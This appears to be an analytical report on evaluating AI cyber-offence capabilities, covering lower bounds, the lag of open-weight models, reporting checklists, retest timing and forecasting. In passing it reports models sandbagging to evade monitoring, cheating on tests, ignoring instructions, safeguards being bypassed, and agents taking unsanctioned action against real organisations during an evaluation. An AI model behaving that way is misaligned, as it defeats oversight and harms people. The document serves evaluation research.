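The argument fails earlier for the strongest models of 2026. A proxy task is useful only while models fail it, and Astra fails few of the easier ones. Given four attempts at each program, it solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench, a set of privately written programs to reverse-engineer. The tasks it still fails are about as hard as the attacks an evaluator wants to rule out, so those failures provide no safety margin. Strong elicitation also now takes much more time and compute, since a serious attempt may run for days and performance was still improving at 50 million tokens.

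Barnett and Thiergart's weaker kind of ceiling is still conceivable for closed models, because OpenAI can test a version without safeguards while keeping the weights encrypted. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this advantage.

Sandbagging threatens the second premise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when adversarial tests pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted. But an argument that a model lacks a capability needs positive evidence that the model tried, and monitoring provides weaker evidence if the model can evade it. Lower bounds don't have this problem, because a model can't produce a working exploit that is beyond its ability.

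Inability arguments are more promising for weak models. If a model fails even easy tasks after serious elicitation, the margin may be wide enough to allow for a lot of later improvement.

### Three reports that inferred a limit

Developers and laboratories have also inferred limits from much lighter testing. Three examples are Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Code World Model and Beam are open-weight models built largely for programming.

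| | Shanghai AI Lab | Meta | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 18 open and closed models | Code World Model and three other open models | Beam and other open-weight models |
| Limit per attempt | 30 messages on Cybench, 150 steps on simulated attacks | 15 minutes | 1,000 commands |
| Attempts per task | One on Cybench, up to five on simulated attacks | Ten | Not stated |
| Wording | "clear performance ceiling" | "current limitations of frontier LLMs" | "competent but clearly bounded" |

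Shanghai AI Lab's description of a ceiling had the least support. Its limit of 30 messages gave the model about 15 rounds of acting and seeing the result, while Irregular later allowed up to 1,000 in its tests of larger budgets. The best model solved 25% of the Cybench tasks. The fastest human teams had finished nearly all the solved tasks within 11 minutes, and the laboratory described this as a ceiling. But some of the failed runs had reached the message limit, so they were censored. Models also solved two tasks above the supposed ceiling, which had taken the fastest teams 42 and 132 minutes. The results supported a narrower claim, that success fell steeply with difficulty in single runs of about 15 rounds.

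Shanghai AI Lab also found that no model completed an attack across two linked network zones, and concluded that the necessary strategic reasoning was beyond current AI. Nine months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. This shows how quickly a limit described as "current" can go out of date, though it doesn't prove that the 2025 models were better than they looked, because Mythos Preview was newer and had a budget of 100 million tokens. The lab had itself warned that standard benchmarks may underestimate a model's offensive potential.

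Meta tried harder to get its model's best performance. It tested various system prompts, reported the best results, and counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. It chose the 15-minute limit after seeing that almost no successes came later. This is evidence that performance had levelled off, but only for a simple agent with a command line and Python. Meta acknowledges that richer tools might reveal more capability.

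Meta also did not fine-tune the models to remove refusals, even though they sometimes described how to solve a task without doing it, which Meta thought might be an effect of safety training. It skipped the fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is little reassurance when the weights are open, because one expert can remove the refusals and share the modified model with everyone else.

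Meta's best evidence for a limit on Code World Model's capability comes from ten practice machines on Hack The Box, a training site for security professionals. The agents received a description of the target, the kinds of flaw it contained and a list of steps. When an agent failed a step, it received the correct result and could continue. The model still didn't fully compromise any of the machines. This comes close to a proper inability argument, because the test was far easier than the attack in one of Meta's threshold scenarios, the automated takeover of a well-protected company network. The result supports the claim that Code World Model, without further training, was well short of that threshold.

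Meta's testing doesn't support a claim about "frontier LLMs". Meta tested four open models, and the three it used for comparison dated from 2025. Its report is dated 11 May 2026, a month after AISI published the Mythos Preview result. Meta's main conclusion, that releasing Code World Model adds no serious risk beyond that of comparable open models, is narrower and better supported. It rests on a comparison under matched conditions, so it doesn't require knowing the most that any of the models can do. But it assumes that fine-tuning and better tools wouldn't help Code World Model much more than they would help the others.

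Reflection used 50 private challenges from Irregular and ran them in its own general-purpose scaffold, which it had not tuned for cyber security. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges, roughly half of the 21 medium ones, and more of the 14 hard ones than all but one of the models tested. It failed the single expert challenge. Reflection accepts that a stronger scaffold could raise these scores materially, but argues that the drop from medium to hard is too large for this to change the overall conclusion. That argument is weak because hard challenges usually take the most steps and need the best tools, so a poor scaffold would also produce a drop from medium to hard.

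Beam's failures on the easy challenges are also suspicious. Most other models solved all or nearly all of these, yet Beam did better than most of them on the hard ones, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. Beam may have refused some tasks, since Reflection trained it to refuse harmful cyber requests, or it may have had trouble with the tools. Reflection could find out by reading the transcripts, but it doesn't report doing so for this test.

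We learn almost nothing from the expert challenge, because one failure on one task rules out only success rates above 95%. Reflection nevertheless describes expert-level challenges as "essentially out of reach" for the models it tested, even though one of those models solved this one.

Irregular's separate test of Beam is more informative. Beam's average success rates on short tasks ranged from 43% to 60% by category, but it completed none of the long, multi-stage scenarios in CyScenarioBench. Astra solved nine of those ten scenarios at least once, so impossible tasks can't explain all of Beam's failures. The failures are good evidence that Beam was well behind Astra, though Irregular limited its conclusion to the model "in its tested form". Reflection rated Beam's cyber risk as Limited partly because comparable open models already existed and because an open release also helps defenders.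 Neither reason depends on an upper limit to Beam's capability, but the claim "clearly bounded" does, and Reflection's evidence covers only Beam in one scaffold with 1,000 commands.

Reflection has better evidence on sandbagging than OpenAI does. When Reflection's researchers induced Beam to underperform, a monitor detected this with high accuracy. Beam's low scores are therefore less likely to be due to deliberate underperformance than to refusals or an unsuitable scaffold.

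## The measured lag of open-weight models

Reflection defended its release of Beam partly by pointing to comparable open-weight models that already existed. Evaluators also measure how many months open models lag behind closed ones. AISI treats this lag as preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available to everyone, without the same safeguards.

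### How evaluators compute a lag

The method is to take an open model's score, find the closed model that first reached about the same score, and count the months between their releases:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the matching closed model

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures the lag of two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (released in June) and DeepSeek V4-Pro (released in April). Each model made five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack, with 100 million tokens per run. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which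 was almost seven months older.

AISI summarized these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. But V4-Pro's lag on The Last Ones was more than seven months, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. The lag does seem to have narrowed on short tasks. The evidence from cyber ranges is less clear, and AISI considers it weaker because it has few ranges.

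Measuring the lag against released models also makes it change in jumps. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about three months apart, so GLM-5.2's two lags, four months and seven months, differ by only one Anthropic release. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11, then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

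### Why CAISI found eight months

CAISI evaluated V4-Pro in April 2026 and put it about 8 months behind, at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5. This figure gives cyber security the same weight as each of four other domains: software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI combines the benchmarks with a method borrowed from school testing, item response theory. Each model i has a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the fit chooses the values that best explain which models solved which tasks:

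odds that model i solves task j = e^(θᵢ − δⱼ)

On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. V4-Pro scored 800, plus or minus 28, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If GPT-5 was also near 800, the frontier gained about 460 points in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or 57 points a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin equals only about two weeks of progress.

The choice of benchmarks matters far more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4-Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would make the lag about 2 months. CAISI committed to its suite in advance and included non-public tests, so its figure is a more trustworthy measure of general capability, but it's a poor measure of the cyber lag. The only cyber benchmark in CAISI's results table was a set of 285 capture-the-flag challenges. CAISI ran V4-Pro on only part of the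 set and estimated the rest of the score, 32%, from the fitted model.

CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), gives separate results for overall and cyber capability. The model's overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, while its cyber capability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The measured lag therefore differs by two months depending only on which subjects are tested. CAISI and AISI agree about GLM-5.2's cyber capability despite using different tasks, which makes the four-month figure more credible than either result would be alone.

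### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the next strong open model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and before Moonshot published the weights. The assessment does not give a lag in months. Its estimate of overall cyber capability has a wide confidence interval because it is based only on ExploitBench.

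That benchmark gives models credit for each stage of an exploit they reach. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, so part of K3's 8-point lead could reflect differences between test runs. The best US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 didn't reach the final stage, running its own code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models reached it for 20 on average.

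On The Last Ones, K3 averaged 17 steps and completed one of its ten runs. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in AISI's April results, so the usual method gives a lag of about five months. The lag is three months if counted from the first completion by a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. But this match is loose, because Mythos Preview completed the range three times and K3 only once.

The gap in capability can also be wide even when the lag is only a few months. The strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps on the same range. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

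Estimates of how far GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, lags the frontier differ by about one generation of models. NIST put it around four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Its score on a cyber index from Epoch AI matches that of the best closed models 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

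Anthropic's tests support the shorter figure. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is well within sampling error. Anthropic sells competing closed models and may gain if open ones look dangerous, but NIST's estimate also supports the shorter figure.

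| Open model | Evaluator and test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | more than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI, five domains | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all domains | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones, average steps (calculated here) | about 5 |
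| GLM-5.3 | NIST, cyber | about 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, cyber index | 6 to 7 |

### When the lag is too long or too short

The measured lag of an open-weight model comes from comparing two lower bounds, so it can be too long or too short. Suppose the best closed-model score on a test rises by 5 points a month, and an open model released in July scores 40%, the same as the closed model released in March. The measured lag is four months. If more training would raise the open model's score to 50%, and the closed models already score as high as they can, the open model actually matches the May closed model and the lag is two months. If instead a better setup would add 10 points to every closed model's score and nothing to the open model's, the open model actually matches the January closed model and the lag is six months.

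In general, with g for the unmeasured gap of each kind of model and r for the frontier's gain per month:

true lag = measured lag + (g_closed − g_open) / r

The measured lag of open-weight models can be accurate even when their scores and those of frontier models are both far too low, as long as they are too low by the same amount. When frontier scores are rising quickly, a given error in a score also changes the lag by fewer months.

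Safeguards are one reason the gaps might differ. CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, such as the classifiers that screen requests. Otherwise, blocked attempts would have lowered the closed models' scores and made the lag look too short. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the Kimi K3 comparison therefore doesn't use the closed models as customers get them. For an attacker limited to public versions, an open model that never refuses may be closer to the frontier than its lag suggests, or even more useful than a closed model that outscores it.

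CAISI tested both kinds of model only with their refusal training in place. This probably made little difference to the exploit results, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. V4-Pro refused some of AISI's short tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

The lack of further training matters more. AISI made no special effort to tune the open models and says this probably led it to underestimate them slightly. It did not measure the effect, which may be larger for users who can retrain the model on hacking tasks. If so, the measured lag is too long. Even a small change can affect scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, the model scored 5 to 10% lower without a prompt supplied by Z.ai.

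Equal token budgets may also bias the comparison between open and closed models, because some models need more tokens than others for the same task. AISI repeated its comparison with 50 million tokens per task and all 96 tasks in its suite, and each open model matched the same closed models as before. This is good evidence that the 2.5-million-token cap did not distort the lag on short tasks.

The same number of tokens costs more with some models than with others, however. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could buy 71 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one run of Opus 4.5. The extra runs don't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time. But on tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost 28 cents and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so the open model was already the better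 choice for an attacker with many easy targets and little money.

Memorized answers would make the measured lag shorter than the real one. An open model usually has more recent training data than the older closed model it matches, so it may have seen more published solutions to a public benchmark. The Straits Times reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. Irregular saw this in separate tests, but it is a reason to be careful with the near tie on ExploitBench, which uses published flaws.

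### What changes after release

People can keep improving an open model for years after evaluators test it, by connecting it to better tools, training it on new examples or combining it with other models. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, its developer can add safeguards, ban users or withdraw it. None of these measures works on copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Moonshot published K3's weights under a custom licence after the joint assessment, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but a licence won't stop someone who is willing to break into computers.

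GLM-5.3 shows how quickly the known lower bound on capability can rise. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's account of its tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Kumari reports that the model kept most of its normal abilities after Anthropic altered its weights to weaken the refusals. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) describes an Epoch AI result in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users.

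The weights behind Lee's result may already have had this ability in August, before anyone had tested for it, so the result may not mean that the model itself improved. The consequence for someone assessing risk is similar either way, because the release-day tests gave a lower bound that people later exceeded.

There are limits to how much users will improve an old open model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so retraining it takes hardware that few amateurs have. Most users will also switch to a newer open model instead of improving the old one. However, a single capable group could still improve the old model and share it with everyone.

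### Will Astra-level ability reach open models in 2027?

After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's Peter Haigh put the lag at 4 to 6 months and inferred from it that open models will probably have cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, according to a quote in Help Net Security. AISI's published range was 4 to 7 months, but the extra month doesn't affect his conclusion.

Adding the lag to the date when the closed model appeared gives an estimate of when open-weight models will match it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. AISI tested the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, which gives a later starting point.

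| Lag | From GPT-6 Astra's release | From the test of GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (first completions of The Last Ones) | December 2026 | February 2027 |
| 4 months (AISI's shortest) | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| 7 months (AISI's longest) | April 2027 | June 2027 |
| 10 months (the longest for 2025) | July 2027 | September 2027 |

"During 2027" is a cautious reading of these dates. The lag would have to grow to almost 16 months, more than twice AISI's longest current figure, for open models to reach GPT-6 Astra's level as late as 2028. A much smaller change would move the date to December 2026, since the lag would only have to be slightly shorter than four months.

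The inference assumes that the lag still holds after a large jump in frontier capability. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Since then, GLM-5.3 has matched Mythos Preview on complete exploits, about four months after Mythos Preview was announced, which supports the assumption. The evidence on long attacks is less favourable, as GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

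The lag also depends on whether developers publish their weights. Recently it has depended on a handful of Chinese companies, one of which, Z.ai, held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks of additional safety testing. If these companies or their government decided to keep the strongest models closed, the lag could grow considerably, regardless of the models' capabilities.

"Comparable" can also mean several things. An open model could match Astra on short tasks early in 2027 and still fail Zero Energy, since GLM-5.2 lagged further on the range than on short tasks. AISI's Astra results are also only lower bounds, so an open model could match them well before it can do everything Astra can. A model that only matched those results could already put a network like Zero Energy at risk.

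The forecast is sound for planning, but the measured lag supports a less precise forecast than the table suggests. If developers keep publishing their best weights, the first open-weight model with Astra's demonstrated abilities will most likely appear in the first half of 2027, or later if the long attacks prove harder to copy than the short ones.

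## What a reported bound should state and when to retest

The estimated lag of open-weight models can be too large or too small because it compares two lower bounds. Most of the other results have a similar weakness, even though readers tend to take "at least" to mean that the true value can only be higher.

| Result | What cut the measurement off | Direction of the error | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
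| AISI's short tasks at 2.5 million tokens | The token cap | Mostly too low | The model solved these tasks within the cap |
| METR's "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview | Too few tasks of that length | Either | A 50% horizon of at least 8.5 hours, if METR's task times and curve are right |
| METR's three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating and too few long tasks | Either | Individual successes that a reviewer has confirmed |
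| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | The top of the scale, at 12 runs out of 12 | Too high for defended networks, too low for the model's best speed | Takeover of this network from inside, in at least 78% of runs |
| OpenAI's attacks on hardened products with GPT-6 Astra | An undisclosed number of products tried | Too high if read as a success rate | Astra broke into two hardened products |
| Irregular's failures on hardened targets with GPT-6 Astra | Undisclosed limits on time and tokens | Too low | These runs failed |
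| GLM-5.2's lag of four months | Equal budgets and little tuning | Either | It scored about the same as models four months older on the same test |

Each surviving claim names a system, a target and some conditions, and is narrower than the headline. The claims differ mainly in what it would take to improve them. AISI could improve its result by raising its token cap, and when it did, models solved tasks they had previously failed. METR can't measure a longer horizon that way, because it needs longer tasks and people to time them. OpenAI could settle the doubt about its success rate by publishing one number. If an evaluator reports only "a lower bound", readers can't tell which of these problems applies.

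### Ten items for the report

A reader can work out the surviving claim without rerunning the test if the evaluator reports the following:

1. The exact checkpoint and the date of the test.
2. Whether the developer's safeguards were on.
3. The scaffold, with its tools, internet access and any human help.
4. The budget per attempt, and whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out.
5. The number of attempts, with an interval, and how many targets and scaffolds the evaluator tried.
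6. The longest task, the number of tasks near that length, and the source of the human times.
7. How the evaluator looked for cheating, what it found and how it scored those runs.
8. Known faults in the test, and any stages that they let the model skip.
9. Where the attacker started, and whether anybody defended the target.
10. The most tempting claim that the result does not support.

Evaluators know the gaps in their own test better than anyone who reads the summary. Even if they feel that unsupported claims are the reader's responsibility, one line stating what the result does not support can prevent the most likely misreading.

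Engadget's headline about Zero Energy was that GPT-6.2 Astra "cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours". A fully qualified version would be:

> In tests from 10 to 13 November 2026, a checkpoint of GPT-6.2 Astra took administrator control of the research systems in Zero Energy, a single simulated company network, in all 12 runs. This gives a success rate of at least 78%, with one-sided 95% confidence. The model had its cyber safeguards off and no internet access. It started inside the network without a login and faced automated protection but no response team. The median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens. A router fault let the model skip the externally exposed machines, so the result does not show that it could break in from outside.

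The fastest run took five hours. The scaffold, token limit and cheating checks would still need to go in a methods table. A newspaper wouldn't print this much detail, but a headline has room for the two conditions that change the meaning most, as in "AI takes over unwatched practice network from inside".

### What published guidance covers

Researchers often leave out even the simplest of these items. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of the test, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. The fields did not include cyber security, whose evaluators may do better. The paper proposes a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, which journals could add to their existing standards.

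Governments have agreed on some of the same items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has nine countries and the European Union as members. Its July guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), asks evaluators to record the model version, the safeguards and the number of trials, state the uncertainty, keep full logs and look for cheating. It also asks for the reasoning effort (a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers) and the provider, both of which the list above would put under the scaffold. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same open-weight model with different context lengths or numerical precision, and so with materially different capabilities.

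The main gaps for cyber evaluators are agentic evaluations and the interpretation of results, both of which NAAIMES leaves out of scope. Every test in the table above is agentic, and deciding which claims a result supports is part of interpretation. NAAIMES notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

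NAAIMES also has a rule that is hard to follow in cyber tests. To keep evaluators from tuning a scaffold to the test, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. On a suite of 71 short tasks, that leaves 14 to 21 for the score, and even a perfect result on 14 tasks supports a lower bound of only 81% on the solve rate. A cyber range is a single network and can't be split, so an evaluator who improves a scaffold on one range needs a second range to show that the improvement carries over.

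NIST has gone further on agents in its draft of NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI released in January 2026 and left open for comment until the end of March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NAAIMES was still linking to the draft in July. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praises the draft's coverage of scaffolds, of budgets in tokens, time or cost, and of the conditions under which an agent should stop. The draft's "Report Qualified Claims" practice is the closest any of this guidance comes to the tenth item.

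Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that NIST presents the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers run every task five times and want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They point out that two models with the same average score can fail differently, one always on the same tasks and the other on different tasks each time. The second model is more useful to an attacker who can retry. The Box Commons notes that NIST treats an evaluation as a single event and gives no advice on how often to repeat it or what should prompt a repeat.

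AISI's work covers other parts of the list. Its elicitation protocol deals with scaffolds and prompts and warns against letting test data leak into tuning, but the post describing it sets no retest dates. AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for a test by checking whether increasing the budget eventually stops helping a model solve harder tasks. No model completed the range The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so we learn very little about a model from its failure there at 10 million. A minimum budget would still apply only to one setup.

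Published cyber tasks can help attackers and end up in the training data of later models. According to AISI's summary, the Canadian institute advises being as open as possible about the purpose and method while withholding sensitive datasets. An evaluator can report all ten items without publishing any tasks. Keeping the tasks private also lets the evaluator reuse them in a retest.

### How results age

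A valid success remains true of the model that achieved it, but it may become less relevant as the target's owners fix the flaws the model exploited or the developer withdraws the model.

A failure becomes weaker evidence of a model's limits as tools improve and tokens get cheaper. The elasticity of 0.65 calculated earlier from AISI's figures gives a rough estimate of the effect of price. If tokens become ten times cheaper, an attacker can buy ten times as many with the same money. That would lengthen the time horizon by a factor of 10^0.65, or about 4.5, if the elasticity still holds at the larger token budget.

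Claims about "the best models" age fastest, because they can expire with the next release. Some are out of date when they appear. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. At the time of testing, the median paper's models trailed the frontier by 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on Epoch AI's capability index. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the test date for most papers, and among the 746 analyzed papers that stated it, the median gap was about a third as large. They did not rerun any tests, so they can't say how many conclusions a newer model would overturn.

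### Setting a review date

If the frontier time horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t months. A reader who can tolerate a figure that is too low by a factor of F should therefore look for a new one after

t = D × log₂ F

With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months and a tolerated factor of 4, the review is due after 9.4 months. By then, if the published horizon was 2 hours, the frontier would be about 8 hours. If the tolerated factor were only 2, the review would be due after 4.7 months.

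The review date is only as reliable as the doubling-time estimate. In November 2025, AISI estimated 8 months, which would have put the review for a factor of 4 in March 2027. Three months later the estimate was 4.7 months, and the same formula would have moved the review to about September 2026. It is safer to use the short end of the range and to recalculate whenever the estimate changes.

The formula also assumes that the figure was accurate on the day of the test. If it was already too low by a factor of g, only F/g of the tolerance is left:

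t = D × log₂ (F / g)

Raising the token budget lengthened AISI's frontier horizon about sevenfold. For a reader concerned about attackers who can afford the larger budget, g for the capped figure is therefore at least 7. With F = 4, the formula gives −3.8 months, so the capped figure was already overdue for review when AISI measured it. Testing at a larger budget would help this reader more than testing more often.

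Because models arrive in jumps, an evaluator shouldn't wait for the review date if one of these things happens first:

- The developer releases a new checkpoint, even under the same name.
- A stronger model comes out, if the claim was about the frontier.
- The weights become public, or someone finds a reliable way around the safeguards.
- A new scaffold or tool raises scores sharply on similar tasks.
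- Token prices fall about eightfold, which at an elasticity of 0.65 is enough to lengthen the horizon fourfold.
- Someone finds a fault in the test or a kind of cheating that the original review didn't look for.
- A model does something in a real incident that the tests suggested it could not do.

An evaluator that finds a fault or a new kind of cheating may not need new runs. If it kept the logs, as NAAIMES recommends, it can search the old transcripts and rescore them, even for models that are no longer available.

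### When to withdraw a floor

A lower bound that states its conditions can be shown to be wrong in several ways. A vague one, such as "at least capable of serious attacks", can fairly be criticised as unfalsifiable, because a later test that finds more capability is consistent with the bound, and the evaluator can blame poor elicitation if a test finds less.

The most direct way to overturn a reported lower bound is to read the transcripts and find that the model cheated, remembered a published answer or had help that the evaluator didn't report. If the claim rested only on the affected run, the evaluator has to withdraw it. A fault in the test may invalidate only part of a claim, as with the Zero Energy router.

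Reruns can refute a stated rate. Suppose another team ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy twelve more times under the same conditions. If the true success rate were 78%, six or fewer successes would occur only about 3% of the time, so a result of six would be good evidence that the 78% floor was too high. If nothing else had changed between the two sets of runs, the combined 18 successes in 24 runs would support a rate of at least 56%. The new failures would not refute the claim that the model can take over the network at all, because one genuine success is enough to establish it.

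A lower bound can also be wrong because a correct score was misinterpreted. Jo and Wilson's *Position*, a 2025 paper on the theory behind capability scores, argues that a score is evidence of capability only under some view of what it means to be capable at the task. For example, nobody disputes GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, but that score can't serve as a lower bound on its ability to exploit unfamiliar flaws.

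Evaluators who report a lower bound often add that the true capability is "probably much higher". The sceptic is right that no test result can contradict this remark unless the evaluator says how much higher and under what conditions. The remark is a prediction separate from the bound, and an evaluator who makes it should give a number and a date.

### What retesting costs

Tokens are a small part of the cost of retesting. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 short tasks cost about $3,550 per model. Twelve runs of the Zero Energy range at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000. But AISI spent five months building that range, and since GPT-6.2 Astra has solved it every time, it can't show that a successor has a higher success rate. Retesting is expensive when it requires a new test, because staff have to design it, secure it and read the transcripts.

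Confirming that a model can't do a task costs far more than confirming that it can. Ruling out a success rate above 1% takes 299 straight failures, which would cost about $50,000 at $168 a run.

Evaluators can run fewer trials by stopping early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that ends sampling when the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. The planned test in the accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, had 200 items with ten repetitions each, or 2,000 trials. Across nine settings, the tool removed 57% to 97% of these trials without changing the overall conclusions, leaving 60 to 860.

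The savings will be smaller for cyber ranges. AISI tested optstop on public benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and writing, and it accepts that leaner designs leave less to cut, and twelve runs on one network is already a lean design. Optstop saves whole runs rather than tokens within a run, so it can't make up for a token budget that is too small. When a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, optstop requires more data before it stops, because one rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for.

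The French institute advises evaluators with little money to ask what result would change their next step, run a light test first, and go deeper only if it shows a signal. For a retest, this usually means starting with the tasks that the model nearly solved or that the budget cut short. New successes there raise the lower bound for those tasks, but adding them to the old score would inflate the success rate, as may have happened in Lyptus's rerun of GPT-5.3 Codex.

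Retesting also carries a risk of harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it has since tightened the security of its test environment. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that CAISI (now CAISSI) helped write ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents during training and evaluation. A retest with a stronger model, a larger budget and fewer safeguards gives a better lower bound, but the model could also do more damage if the isolation fails. An evaluator who can't contain such a test should postpone it and mark the old result as overdue for review.

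## Forecasting from lower bounds

Policymakers and companies often need an estimate before the next retest. To predict in December what the best models will do in June, they must extend a trend, and in cyber security most of the points on that trend are lower bounds. A forecast can also go wrong if the forecaster hasn't decided exactly what to predict.

### Three targets

A question about how good AI will be at hacking by a certain date can refer to a score under a fixed protocol, the best score anyone will publish, or what AI can do in the real world. The rule for settling the answer afterwards determines which.

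| Target | Example of a question | What changes the answer besides the models |
|---|---|---|
| Score under a fixed protocol | What 80% horizon will AISI report on its short tasks, at 2.5 million tokens, for the best model released by June 2027? | Revisions to the tasks or the fitting method |
| Best published score | What is the longest 80% cyber horizon that anyone will have published by June 2027? | Evaluators' budgets, scaffolds and mistakes |
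| Real-world capability | Will an AI system take over a monitored company network without human help by June 2027? | Access, safeguards, defenders, and whether anyone finds out |

The fixed-protocol score is the easiest to extrapolate because the conditions stay the same. The best published score can rise without any new model if somebody runs an existing one with a larger budget or a better scaffold. Because it is a maximum, lucky runs and undetected cheating also inflate it. Forecasters often can't correct for differences in method because sources don't report them. McFadyen and colleagues looked up how 61 sources had run the benchmarks in their study, and 42 did not report a token budget.

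*CT0* (2026) presents a model for cyber security work. In discussing its own comparisons, it warns that a best-of-several score can't be plotted on the same axis as a single-attempt score at a fixed budget, because the two differ even for the same model. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. If a chart shows the single-attempt rate one year and the best-of-five rate the next, the score nearly triples even though the model hasn't changed.

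Rankings depend on the budget too. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer science research, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led when runs had to be very cheap, and Claude Opus 5.5 led at the largest budgets. A question about who will have the best model should therefore specify a budget.

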